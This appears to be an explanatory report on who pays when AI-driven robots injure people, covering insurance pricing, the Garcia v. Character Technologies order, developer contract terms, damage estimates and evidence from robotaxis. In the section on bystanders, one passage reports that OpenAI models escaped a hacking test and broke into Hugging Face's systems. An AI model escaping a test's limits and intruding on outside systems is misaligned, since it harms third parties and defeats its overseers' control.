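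CPIC bases its policy on what Zhang calls "humanized risk assessment", which simulates patterns of human behaviour to estimate a machine's mechanical risks. This considers how a robot might move, but it seems to test the machine more than any particular AI model.

YAS's *Robotics & humanoids* advertises a system from YAS, a company that works with insurers in Asia, that continuously scores each robot's risk from its own data, in under 200 milliseconds. YAS's *Axonex security-robot fleet* describes a pilot with 100 patrol robots in Hong Kong, in which the company adds a layer of protection above standard cover from the insurer Zurich. The layer is for rare, severe failures, such as a bad firmware update that disables a whole fleet. If a new model made the robots pass too close to people, their scores should get worse, even if nobody told the insurer about the update. But the premium may not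 change when the score does, and the system would detect a dangerous model only after the model was already controlling robots among people.

Specialist AI insurers have better tools for judging a model but mostly apply them to other risks. The insurer for aiSure has to judge how well a particular AI system performs before it can agree on a target. AIUC requires certification against AIUC-1 and quarterly tests by a third party. A robot insurer could copy either approach, using near misses or contact force instead of error rates. But certification is pass or fail, so a developer whose model had passed would gain nothing from making it safer unless the price also depended on the score.

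Software can affect the price of insurance when the insurer has enough data. The American insurer Lemonade, for example, charges Tesla drivers about half as much per mile while the car's Full Self-Driving software is on. Robot insurers have much less data, and nobody has established how many fewer injuries a better score on a safety test predicts. Limited access to the models also makes risk harder to price. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis, mainly about models with strong hacking skills, in which Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases and benchmarks that are too easy leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". An insurer would likewise need Google DeepMind's cooperation to test the VLAs that the company restricts to selected partners.

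A safer model could still earn a discount indirectly, through a better claims record. For a large fleet, this might work within a year or two. A warehouse with ten robots, at the middle rate, would expect one injury every five years and have an 82% chance of a year without any. With a model twice as safe, the chance would be 90%. An insurer couldn't tell the two models apart from one such warehouse's record, so it would have to pool claims from many customers and sort them by model version. That requires somebody to record the version at the time of every accident.

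Updates make even that difficult. If an insurer gave the warehouse a discount for running a well-tested model, the discount would stay in force until renewal even after the overnight update replaced that model. The insurer could require notice of every update and reserve the right to change the price, but the warehouse may not know about the update. If the policy is sold by the day, the insurer can charge a new price the morning after an update, provided the maker has told it about the change.

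## How much of the cost reaches the developer of the model?

Insurers charge the companies that make and use robots, and no published premium depends on the foundation model. The model developer therefore pays for an injury only if the injured person sues it, or if a company that has already paid can recover money from it. Injured people in the US have a plausible claim against a developer, though courts have barely tested such claims. Robot makers have a much weaker claim, because developers write contracts that leave nearly all the cost with their customers.

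### Suing the developer as a component maker

A humanoid contains parts from many companies, and US law has a long-standing rule for the suppliers of such parts. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order in a lawsuit over a chatbot, applies that rule to an AI model. The maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of these situations:

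- The component itself was defective, and it caused the harm.
- The component maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A company that supplies motors that have no defects and leaves the rest of the design to its customer is therefore not liable, even if the customer uses them to build a dangerous robot.

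In the warehouse example, the driver would first argue that the model was defective, since the previous version had followed the same instruction safely. The developer would reply that every foundation model misreads some instructions, that robot makers know this, and that the defect was in the robot, because one misreading was enough to make it swing a crate into a person. If the jury agreed, then to recover from the developer, the driver would have to show that the developer had helped design the robot around the model.

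The developer's share of the cost depends on how closely it worked with the robot's maker. A maker that connects its robot to Google's ER 2 planner through the public programming interface may never speak to anyone at Google. Google DeepMind works more closely with Boston Dynamics, through joint research, but even joint work may not be enough to make a developer liable. The Florida order cites an earlier case, Bearint v. Johnson Controls, in which a supplier had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court held that this collaboration alone was not substantial participation, since most components have to fit a finished product. Adapting a VLA to a particular robot's hands looks a lot like designing a seat for a particular car. A developer that also chose the robot's sensors, set its speed limits or approved it for work near people would be much easier to sue.

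### What the court decided in Garcia

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. According to her complaint, the founders had built a language model called LaMDA while working at Google, but Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

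Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claim against Google proceed, because Garcia alleged that people at Google had invented and first built the app's underlying model, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. The court said Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public.

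The court also accepted that Google's computing services supported the claim of substantial participation, because Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without them. This seems the weakest part of the ruling. A factory also needs electricity to make its products, but the power company does not help to design them by supplying it.

If a robot maker reads a developer's research papers and trains its own model, the developer should face little risk of liability, because the maker is using similar technology rather than the developer's actual component. A maker that downloads and installs the developer's model weights is using the actual component, even if the weights were free. The order doesn't settle how a court would treat that case.

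The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, so product liability claims over video games that allegedly inspired violence have failed. The court held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not from ideas expressed in it. It cited a Florida trial court that had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit somebody.

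This reasoning helps a person hurt by a robot more than it helped Garcia, because a swinging arm does not express an idea. The court was not prepared at that stage to accept the defence that a chatbot's output is free speech, and that defence also looks weak for a model that outputs target angles for a robot's elbow. A developer might try it for a planner that writes out its steps in words, but those words are instructions to another program.

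Two other claims against Google survived, and both could matter to a careful developer. On the negligence claim, the court relied on a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty to reduce it. A court can therefore expect more of a developer that keeps more control over its model. A developer that runs a planner on its own servers can switch it off within minutes of an accident, but one that has published its weights cannot recall them.

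The other claim was for aiding and abetting, which requires substantial help and actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Ignoring warning signs is not enough. Garcia relied on internal Google reports about the dangers of LaMDA. A robot model's published failure rate would probably not prove that its developer knew a particular maker was selling a defective robot, but accident reports from that maker might.

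The order has less legal weight than the headlines suggested. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow the order. Google denied the allegations, and its spokesperson told Law360 that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

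The parties then settled, so no jury decided whether Google had supplied a component. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 shows the agreement included Google and both founders, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it.

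The order still helps a person hurt by a robot, because a plaintiff whose claim survives this early stage usually gets access to the developer's internal documents, and many developers would rather settle than hand those over.

### What a robot maker can recover under contract

Suppose the driver sues only the robot maker, which pays the full $3 million and then asks the model developer for a contribution. How much the developer has to pay depends mainly on the contract between the two companies.

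Anyone who uses ER 2 through Google's public interface must accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 23 March. ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks companies' terms, still had the same version on 21 October. A clause headed "Hardware Safety" covers models that can control robots. The customer accepts that Google has not tested the models with all robots, that they may act unpredictably, and that Google does not warrant their safety. The customer also agrees to operate the robot "completely at your own risk".

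Like the planner's model card, the same clause prohibits safety-critical use, but it also covers areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause property damage. Read broadly, the ban could rule out a robot that puts away plates. But Google also asks customers in the clause to use discretion before they put a model into commercial or public use, which would make little sense if it had banned nearly all such use. A court might therefore limit the ban to settings like Google's two examples, healthcare and transportation. Either way, a maker that sues Google after an accident can expect Google to argue that the maker broke the contract.

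Another clause makes customers "solely responsible for the actions and tasks performed" by agentic services. The only example Google names is software that operates a computer, but a planner that directs a robot through a list of jobs also seems to fit.

DeepMind's contracts with the partners that use its VLAs are private. A company as large as Hyundai, which controls Boston Dynamics, may have negotiated better terms. But CSIS reports that even large businesses routinely accept terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because there are only a few such developers.

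OpenAI has no special clause for robots, even though its general models can now control them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for what its agentic features do and for supervising them appropriately. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for business customers limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A summary by ConductAtlas gives the same limit for the version dated January 2026.

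If the maker in the warehouse example had paid OpenAI $200,000 in fees that year, it could recover at most $200,000 of its $3 million. It would first have to prove that OpenAI broke the agreement, and OpenAI promises little in that agreement beyond a service that matches its documentation. For test versions, OpenAI accepts no liability at all. The limit does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a maker would try to prove one of those.

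The agreement can also require the customer to pay OpenAI. The customer promises to indemnify (reimburse) OpenAI for outsiders' claims related to the customer's own applications, and the twelve-month limit does not apply to that promise. A robot that runs on OpenAI's models is presumably such an application. If the driver sued OpenAI and won $900,000, OpenAI could ask the maker to pay that sum and OpenAI's legal fees. The maker would have one decent argument against paying, because many American courts will not make one company pay for another's carelessness unless the contract makes that intention clear, and OpenAI's clause does not mention OpenAI's own carelessness.

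OpenAI's promise in return is limited to claims that its services or their output infringe intellectual property. According to CSIS, the similar promises from Anthropic, Microsoft and Google exclude bodily injury and wrongful death.

Nvidia's terms are the simplest. Nvidia (2025) licenses its open models "as is", accepts no liability to the user under any legal theory unless the law requires it, and requires the user to indemnify it against any third-party claim related to the model. Such terms are normal for a free product, but they fit poorly with the release post for GR00T N1.7, in which Nvidia (2026) calls the model "factory-floor ready". Nvidia also offers a version for surgical robots, which Nvidia's *GR00T-H-N1.7* describes as ready for commercial use. Google, by contrast, forbids safety-critical use of its robot models in healthcare.

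It is not certain which licence applies to GR00T N1.7. The user hrayo712 points out in *License not Apache 2.0 ?* that the model card names Nvidia's own licence, while the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub names Apache 2.0. Both licences disclaim liability, but Apache 2.0 imposes no general duty to indemnify the developer. A robot maker should find out which licence it has accepted before it sells anything.

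### Why the terms don't bind a bystander

A contract can only take away the rights of people who agreed to it. The delivery driver never accepted any developer's terms, so the developer could owe the driver the full $3 million even where it would owe the robot maker no more than $200,000. OpenAI's limit applies only to liability "under the agreement", and Nvidia excludes only its liability "to You", the user. In the EU, the new product liability directive also lets the driver sue the developer directly as the manufacturer of a defective component.

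A stranger also has a disadvantage, because they have no contract to enforce. CSIS reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed to this when CSIS published its paper. Without a contract or a settlement, Hugging Face would have to prove in court that OpenAI had broken the law. The driver is in a similar position but has a physical injury, the kind of harm courts are most willing to compensate.

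The terms can still affect the driver's case. The developer will show the jury its ban on safety-critical use and argue that the maker misused the model. That argument is good if the maker is a start-up the developer has never heard of, but much weaker if the developer has published videos of its model running the same robot.

After the driver wins, an indemnity may shift the developer's share of the damages back to the robot's maker, but only up to what the maker can pay. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can reimburse a frontier developer for one broken leg but not for a hundred, when the developer would most want the money.

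Lawyers for injured people have another reason to sue the developer from the start. In some states, each company pays only its own share of the damages, and a jury can assign part of the blame to a company that nobody has sued. If the robot maker persuaded the jury that the developer was 30% at fault, a driver with $3 million in damages who had sued only the maker would lose $900,000.

### Which developers are most exposed?

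A developer that licenses its model to a robot maker has some protection against liability. To hold the developer liable, the driver has to prove that the model was defective or that the developer helped to design the robot. If the driver succeeds, the developer may still recover its share from the maker.

A developer that publishes its weights usually faces even less risk of liability. The robot's maker will often have trained the model further, so the injured person has to show that the fault was already in the original. If only the maker's version swings the crate when the accident is replayed, the claim against the original developer will probably fail.

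A company that trains the model and also sells the robot has none of this protection. It cannot blame a component supplier for the model or ask a customer to indemnify it as the maker. It also gains little from arguing that software is not a product, because it sells a robot. If it also operates the robots for its customers, it can be liable for careless supervision and may have to pay the whole $3 million.

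At present, these are mostly robot makers such as AGIBOT and Figure, not frontier developers, though OpenAI's planned humanoid could change that.

A frontier developer could try to protect itself by selling robots through a subsidiary, because courts rarely make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts. Florida's test, set out in the Garcia order, requires that the parent completely dominated the subsidiary, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and caused the injury through that misuse. But if the parent trained the robot's model, the driver could still sue it as a component maker. The two companies would probably have designed the robot together, which would make substantial participation easier to prove.

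### How a frontier developer would pay

CSIS, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has insurance of up to $300 million for "emerging AI risks", arranged through the broker Aon. It is unclear from that description whether the policy would cover a broken leg. If it did, it could pay for 100 injuries like the driver's.

This is not much insurance for a company of OpenAI's size. A single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover in established lines such as property insurance. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for frontier developers, meaning they will not commit enough capital to this one risk.

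OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore reportedly looked into captive insurers. A captive is a subsidiary that a company sets up and funds to insure itself, and it sometimes passes part of the risk to a reinsurer. Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A captive makes it easier to set money aside, but the parent company still pays for any loss that the captive has not reinsured.

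Developers also pay directly. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, enough to compensate 500 people with injuries like the driver's. It has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements.

Self-insurance has mixed effects on safety. Unlike an insured company, a developer that insures itself keeps the full saving from every injury it prevents. But an outside insurer can require tests before it agrees to cover a model, while a captive insurer can't realistically refuse to cover the developer that owns it.

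### How large is the exposure?

A developer's expected annual cost from serious injuries is:

Robots × serious injuries per robot per year × average award × developer's share

Nobody has published reliable figures for any of these, so the inputs here are assumptions, chosen to match earlier examples:

- The fleet has 10,000 robots, all running the same developer's model.
- Each robot causes 0.0004 serious injuries a year, the middle rate from the insurance example (2% of 20 injuries per 1,000 robots).
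- The average award is $3 million.
- The developer pays 30% and the robot maker pays 70%.

The result is 10,000 × 0.0004 × $3 million × 0.3 = $3.6 million a year. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every seriously injured person sues and wins, that the model is partly to blame each time, and that the maker never reimburses the developer. It leaves out minor injuries, which rarely justify a lawsuit.

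Suppose the frontier developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, and the robot maker is a start-up with revenue of $100 million a year. The developer's $3.6 million share of the cost equals about 38 minutes of its revenue, while the maker's $8.4 million share equals a month of its revenue.

| Scenario | Total awards | Developer pays | Share of its revenue | Maker pays | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
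| Injury rate ten times lower | $1.2 million | $0.36 million | 0.0007% | $0.84 million | 0.8% |
| Middle injury rate | $12 million | $3.6 million | 0.007% | $8.4 million | 8.4% |
| Injury rate ten times higher | $120 million | $36 million | 0.07% | $84 million | 84% |
| One faulty update, worst case | $300 million | $90 million | 0.18% | $210 million | 210% |

If the developer also made the robots, it would pay the whole $12 million, which is only 0.024% of its revenue. If it licensed the model to a robot maker that fully indemnified it and honoured the indemnity, it would pay nothing.

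Ordinary accidents would matter to the developer as a whole only if there were far more robots. At the middle rate and a 30% share, the cost of these accidents would reach 1% of the developer's revenue with about 1.4 million robots. IDC's forecast for the entire humanoid market in 2030 is a little over half that number.

Total revenue may be the wrong comparison for the people who run a developer's robotics business. If they charged $1,000 a year per robot, they would earn $10 million from this fleet, and $3.6 million in damages would take more than a third of it, which they would certainly notice. They could respond by making the model safer, but it would be quicker to raise the price by $360 per robot or ask the lawyers for a stronger indemnity.

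#### One faulty update

The fourth row of the table applies the warehouse accident to the whole fleet. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the new model misreads a routine instruction once in 5,000 attempts and that each robot receives the instruction 50 times a day. The fleet would then attempt the instruction 500,000 times on the first day and misread it 100 times. If every misreading seriously injured someone, the awards would total $300 million.

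That is a worst case, because most of the robots would swing their crates without hitting anyone. If one misreading in ten caused a serious injury, the total would be $30 million and the developer's share $9 million. But the maker might take several days to connect the accidents and withdraw the update, which could lead to more injuries.

In the worst case, the start-up would owe more than two years' revenue and would probably go bankrupt, making its indemnity nearly worthless. In states where an injured person can collect full damages from any liable company, the developer could have to pay almost the whole $300 million, less whatever the start-up and its insurers had paid. The $300 million is as much as OpenAI's entire reported insurance cover, but only about two days of the developer's assumed revenue.

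#### Punitive damages

American juries can also award punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to compensation. They generally require conduct much worse than carelessness, such as knowingly ignoring a serious danger. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that when the compensation is already large, the limit may be about equal to it.

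The developer might therefore owe $3 million to $27 million in punitive damages for the driver's injury alone, in addition to its $900,000 share of the compensation. If juries awarded punitive damages for all 100 injuries in the worst case, the developer would pay $390 million to $2.8 billion in total, including compensation, or 0.8% to 5.6% of its revenue. The upper figure is unlikely, because judges often reduce awards that punish a company repeatedly for the same conduct. Some states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so the developer might have to pay much of the money itself.

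How much the developer pays would depend heavily on what it knew. If its engineers had seen the new model swing loads towards people in testing, and managers released it anyway to meet a launch date, a jury could well award punitive damages. Those damages would be harder to justify if the developer never ran the test, but that omission would make the company easier to sue for negligence.

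## Have liability and insurance made other technologies safer?

A developer that pays 30% or often none of the awards for injuries its robot model causes has less reason to prevent them than one that pays the full amount. General-purpose robots are too new for anyone to have measured how much this matters. But researchers have studied how liability and insurance affect drivers, pilots and employers, and self-driving cars offer a close comparison.

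### The theory

In the 1980s Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the standard theory of how liability affects safety. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take a precaution whenever that costs less than the harm it prevents. More generally, the company spends whatever amount x makes this total as small as possible:

x + s × n(x) × h

Here n(x) is the number of injuries the company expects after spending x on safety, h is the average cost of an injury, and s is the share of that cost the company pays. If s is 1, the company's total cost equals society's, so the company chooses the amount of safety that is best overall.

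Accidents involving the fleet of 10,000 robots from the previous section lead to $12 million in awards a year. Suppose an extra week of testing for each update costs the developer $1 million a year and halves the injuries, while a month of testing costs $2.5 million and cuts them by three quarters. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

| Extra testing | Cost of testing | Total awards | Developer's total if it pays all awards | If it pays 30% | If it pays 10% |
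|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 12 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| A week | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| A month | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

A developer that pays all the awards chooses a month of testing. If it pays 30% of them, it stops after a week, and if it pays 10%, it does no extra testing, even though a month would save $6.5 million a year overall. The robot maker, which pays the rest, could in principle pay the developer to test for longer, but it would need a way to tell whether the testing had made the model safer.

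Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains why companies may not expect to pay in full for the harm they cause. Some cannot afford to. A start-up with $5 million can lose only $5 million, even if its robots cause $300 million of harm. A precaution that removes a 5% chance of that harm is therefore worth $15 million to society but only $250,000 to the start-up. Other companies avoid paying because nobody can trace the harm to them, or because the injured person doesn't sue, as with most broken fingers.

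The theory also distinguishes between negligence and strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company can avoid paying for accidents by being as careful as the court requires, so the rule works well if judges and juries know how much care is reasonable. They don't need to know this under strict liability, because the company pays for accidents even when it was careful. That also gives the company a reason to consider how many robots to put among people.

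### What insurers can add

Insurance can remove much of the safety incentive that liability creates, because a robot maker whose premium never changes gains little from preventing an injury. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can restore that incentive, sometimes better than a government regulator can. Insurers can charge safer customers less, set deductibles, refuse to cover customers who don't take certain precautions, and send inspectors. An insurer also handles claims from thousands of customers, so it may learn which precautions work before any one customer does.

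CSIS gives several American examples. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape local building rules. Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces such codes and set prices accordingly. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), founded in 1959, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. These examples show that insurers can set standards that others follow, but not how many fires or deaths insurers prevented, because governments and manufacturers were also working on safety.

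Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), arguing that insurers often lack the means or the motive to reduce risk. For example, an insurer might spend $10 million finding out which robot models are dangerous, only for competitors to copy its prices. Safer customers can also be less profitable in the long run. In the earlier premium example, costs and profit took 30% of a $3,000 premium, or $900. If the robots became twice as safe and competition halved the premium, the same 30% would be only $450. The insurer would gain from fewer injuries until it had to lower its price, but it would have no lasting reason to make accidents very rare.

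Evidence from car insurance suggests that liability makes drivers more careful and that insurance weakens this effect. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states as their insurance and liability laws changed over almost three decades. Traffic deaths rose when compulsory insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers and when no-fault laws limited drivers' liability. Compulsory insurance may still be worthwhile because it compensates crash victims who would otherwise get nothing.

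### How safe are self-driving cars?

A robotaxi, like the robot in the warehouse example, is a heavy machine that moves among people under the control of trained software. It also records its surroundings and receives updates that can change how a whole fleet behaves. Most of the good evidence is about Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

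*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, is the study closest to an insurer's own work. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re and at Waymo counted liability claims, in which other people sought money for damage or injuries, over 25.3 million driverless miles. They compared these with Swiss Re's claims data for human drivers, adjusted for where the cars were driving. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 expected from human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the 26 expected.

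Newer cars with driver-assistance features are a harder benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars. Better equipment on human-driven cars therefore accounts for little of the difference in claims.

With only two injury claims, the true reduction from 26 could plausibly be anywhere between about 72% and 99%, allowing for chance alone. Waymo staff also helped write the study, but an independent one from July 2026 reached a similar conclusion. For IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless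 miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. IIHS gets all its funding from car insurers and their associations, which have little reason to exaggerate Waymo's safety.

Waymo's safety record varied by city, so a good record in one place may not carry over to another. Its crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven relatively few miles there.

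Waymo's cars also tend to avoid causing crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the research paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, so they don't seem to achieve their good record by braking unpredictably.

Waymo has published a larger analysis of its own, covering more than 270 million miles up to the end of June 2026. It calculates that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's cars had about 185, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries and 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo chose the method and benefits from the result, but its overall figure for injuries is almost the same as IIHS's.

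Nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead uses reports from every company to compare the types of crashes that automated and human-driven cars have. This comparison can show what tends to go wrong, but not how often crashes happen per mile.

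### Did liability make them safer?

The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is now strong, but none of these studies tests why they are safer. Waymo had many reasons besides liability to build a safe car. States can withdraw its permits, passengers can refuse to ride, and a bad crash could damage Alphabet's reputation. Researchers can't easily separate the effect of liability from the effects of these other pressures. Comparing states with strict and lenient liability laws would not help much, because the company has little reason to write more careful software for one state than for another.

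Some of Waymo's known failures also produce few claims. Its cars have driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive. If a car delays a fire engine by two minutes, nobody may ever establish what difference the delay made. If a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, no one has an injury to sue over. Waymo recalled its software over the school buses in December 2025, after the federal road safety regulator had opened an investigation, which probably prompted the recall.

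#### Cruise

The clearest example of a crash with severe consequences for a developer is the one that led Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to recall its cars. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car driven by a human knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. TechYes' *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023) recounts that Cruise then paused its driverless cars nationwide, amid allegations that it had withheld video from regulators.

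Cruise reportedly paid the woman $8 million to $12 million. State and federal fines, mostly for failing to report the crash properly, totaled about $2 million. These payments were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits was far worse because a robotaxi company has almost nothing to sell without them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The crash surely made that decision easier, but regulators and lost trust seem to have mattered much more than liability.

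#### Benavides v. Tesla

Liability was much more expensive for Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed into a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

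The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* argued that the car should have had three more safety features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*, 2026). In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on the driver, McGee, and 33% on Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) warns, based on the verdict, that blaming the driver may no longer work with juries.

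Tesla's third of the compensation came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending at the latest update, in July, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

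The verdict has clearly changed how Tesla handles lawsuits. Before the trial, it turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, so it presumably expected to lose less than that on average. It has since settled one case after another. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* describes a recent example, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph, killing the car's driver. Electrek puts Tesla's exposure in such lawsuits at up to $14.5 billion, but Tesla will probably pay much less.

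A safety improvement caused by the verdict is harder to find. Electrek notes that the federal regulator had already found Autopilot's driver monitoring "inadequate", and Tesla recalled about two million cars over it in December 2023, about 20 months before the verdict. Similar lawsuits were already under way, so the prospect of paying damages may have contributed to the recall. But the regulator could require a fix for every car, while the jury could only award money to two families.

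The settlement amounts are confidential, so other makers and insurers can't learn from them. Tesla can still take them into account when it designs its next car. Electrek also found that Tesla had redacted the crash description in 99.9% of its federal filings on driver-assistance crashes, whereas General Motors, Ford and Toyota redacted almost none.

The Chamber argues in its brief that verdicts like this one make products less safe. It says Tesla had to pay because the company added one new safety feature but left out others that were not yet standard. If so, a carmaker could protect itself by leaving out the first feature too. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members write nearly 63% of US property and casualty insurance, also signed the brief. Insurers pay many product liability claims, so they don't always want their customers to face more liability.

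The Chamber's argument would be strong if Autopilot had plainly made the car safer and the jury had punished Tesla for offering it. But the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot encouraged drivers to pay less attention, which makes the missing driver monitoring part of the same design. A robot maker could face a similar argument if it advertised a humanoid as safe around people and left out the sensor that detects them. Still, the Chamber is right that high liability costs can keep a safer technology off the market. If robotaxis really cause 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a rule that halved their use would probably cause more deaths than a few extra precautions would prevent.

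#### Small aircraft

A change in American aviation law offers a better test of cause and effect than either car company does. Since 1994, people have generally been unable to sue the maker of a small aircraft over an accident if the aircraft is more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the probability of an aircraft having an accident fell by about 13.6% once its maker was no longer liable.

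Their explanation is that owners and pilots became more careful once they could no longer expect money from the manufacturer. For example, they made fewer night flights and filed more flight plans. The study can't show whether liability improves the design of new aircraft, because engineers had designed these ones decades earlier. But its findings are a good reason not to make the model developer pay the entire cost of robot accidents. A warehouse that expected someone else to pay for everything might let people walk through the aisle while the robot worked.

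### Why it matters who runs the car

Waymo develops the software and is responsible for how its cars drive. Other companies, including Hyundai, build the cars, but if a software error injures someone, there is no human driver to blame and no separate software supplier to sue, so Waymo can expect to pay most of the cost. It also has the records of the crash and can change the software on every car.

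Tesla's customers are supposed to supervise the software in their cars, so the Benavides jury put two thirds of the fault on the driver. Responsibility for a general-purpose robot is often divided further, among a deployer, a robot maker and a model developer.

Suppose a change to the software would cost $2 million and prevent one $3 million injury. A company in Waymo's position would save $3 million, so it would make the change. A model developer that pays 30% of the injury's cost would save only $900,000, so it wouldn't. The robot's maker and the warehouse would save the other $2.1 million, but they can't retrain the model and may not know the change is possible.

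Waymo's record is therefore better evidence about companies that both train a model and run the robots than about frontier developers that license a model for robots that others make and run. An example of the first kind is a maker that rents out humanoids running on its own model and supervises them.

### How insurers price automated driving

Lemonade charges Tesla drivers half as much per mile when the car's software is driving. This is the clearest published case of an insurer charging less because particular software is in control. Lemonade can do this because the car records which miles the software drove. A driver who would otherwise pay 10 cents a mile and uses the software for 10,000 miles a year saves $500.

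The discount goes to the driver. Tesla benefits only if cheaper insurance persuades people to buy its cars or software, but that is still a real incentive. Lemonade's price reflects the software together with a human who is supposed to supervise it, on roads where people choose to use it. Some of the discount may come from those roads being easier.

Other insurers want more evidence. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies asked in July for credible data on how often automated cars crash, what causes the crashes, how much they cost and what repairs cost. The association wants those data before insurers rate automated miles differently from human ones. Insurers can't set a price from crash frequency alone. A car that crashes half as often but costs twice as much to repair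 per crash, because a small bump breaks an expensive sensor, would cost an insurer just as much in repairs.

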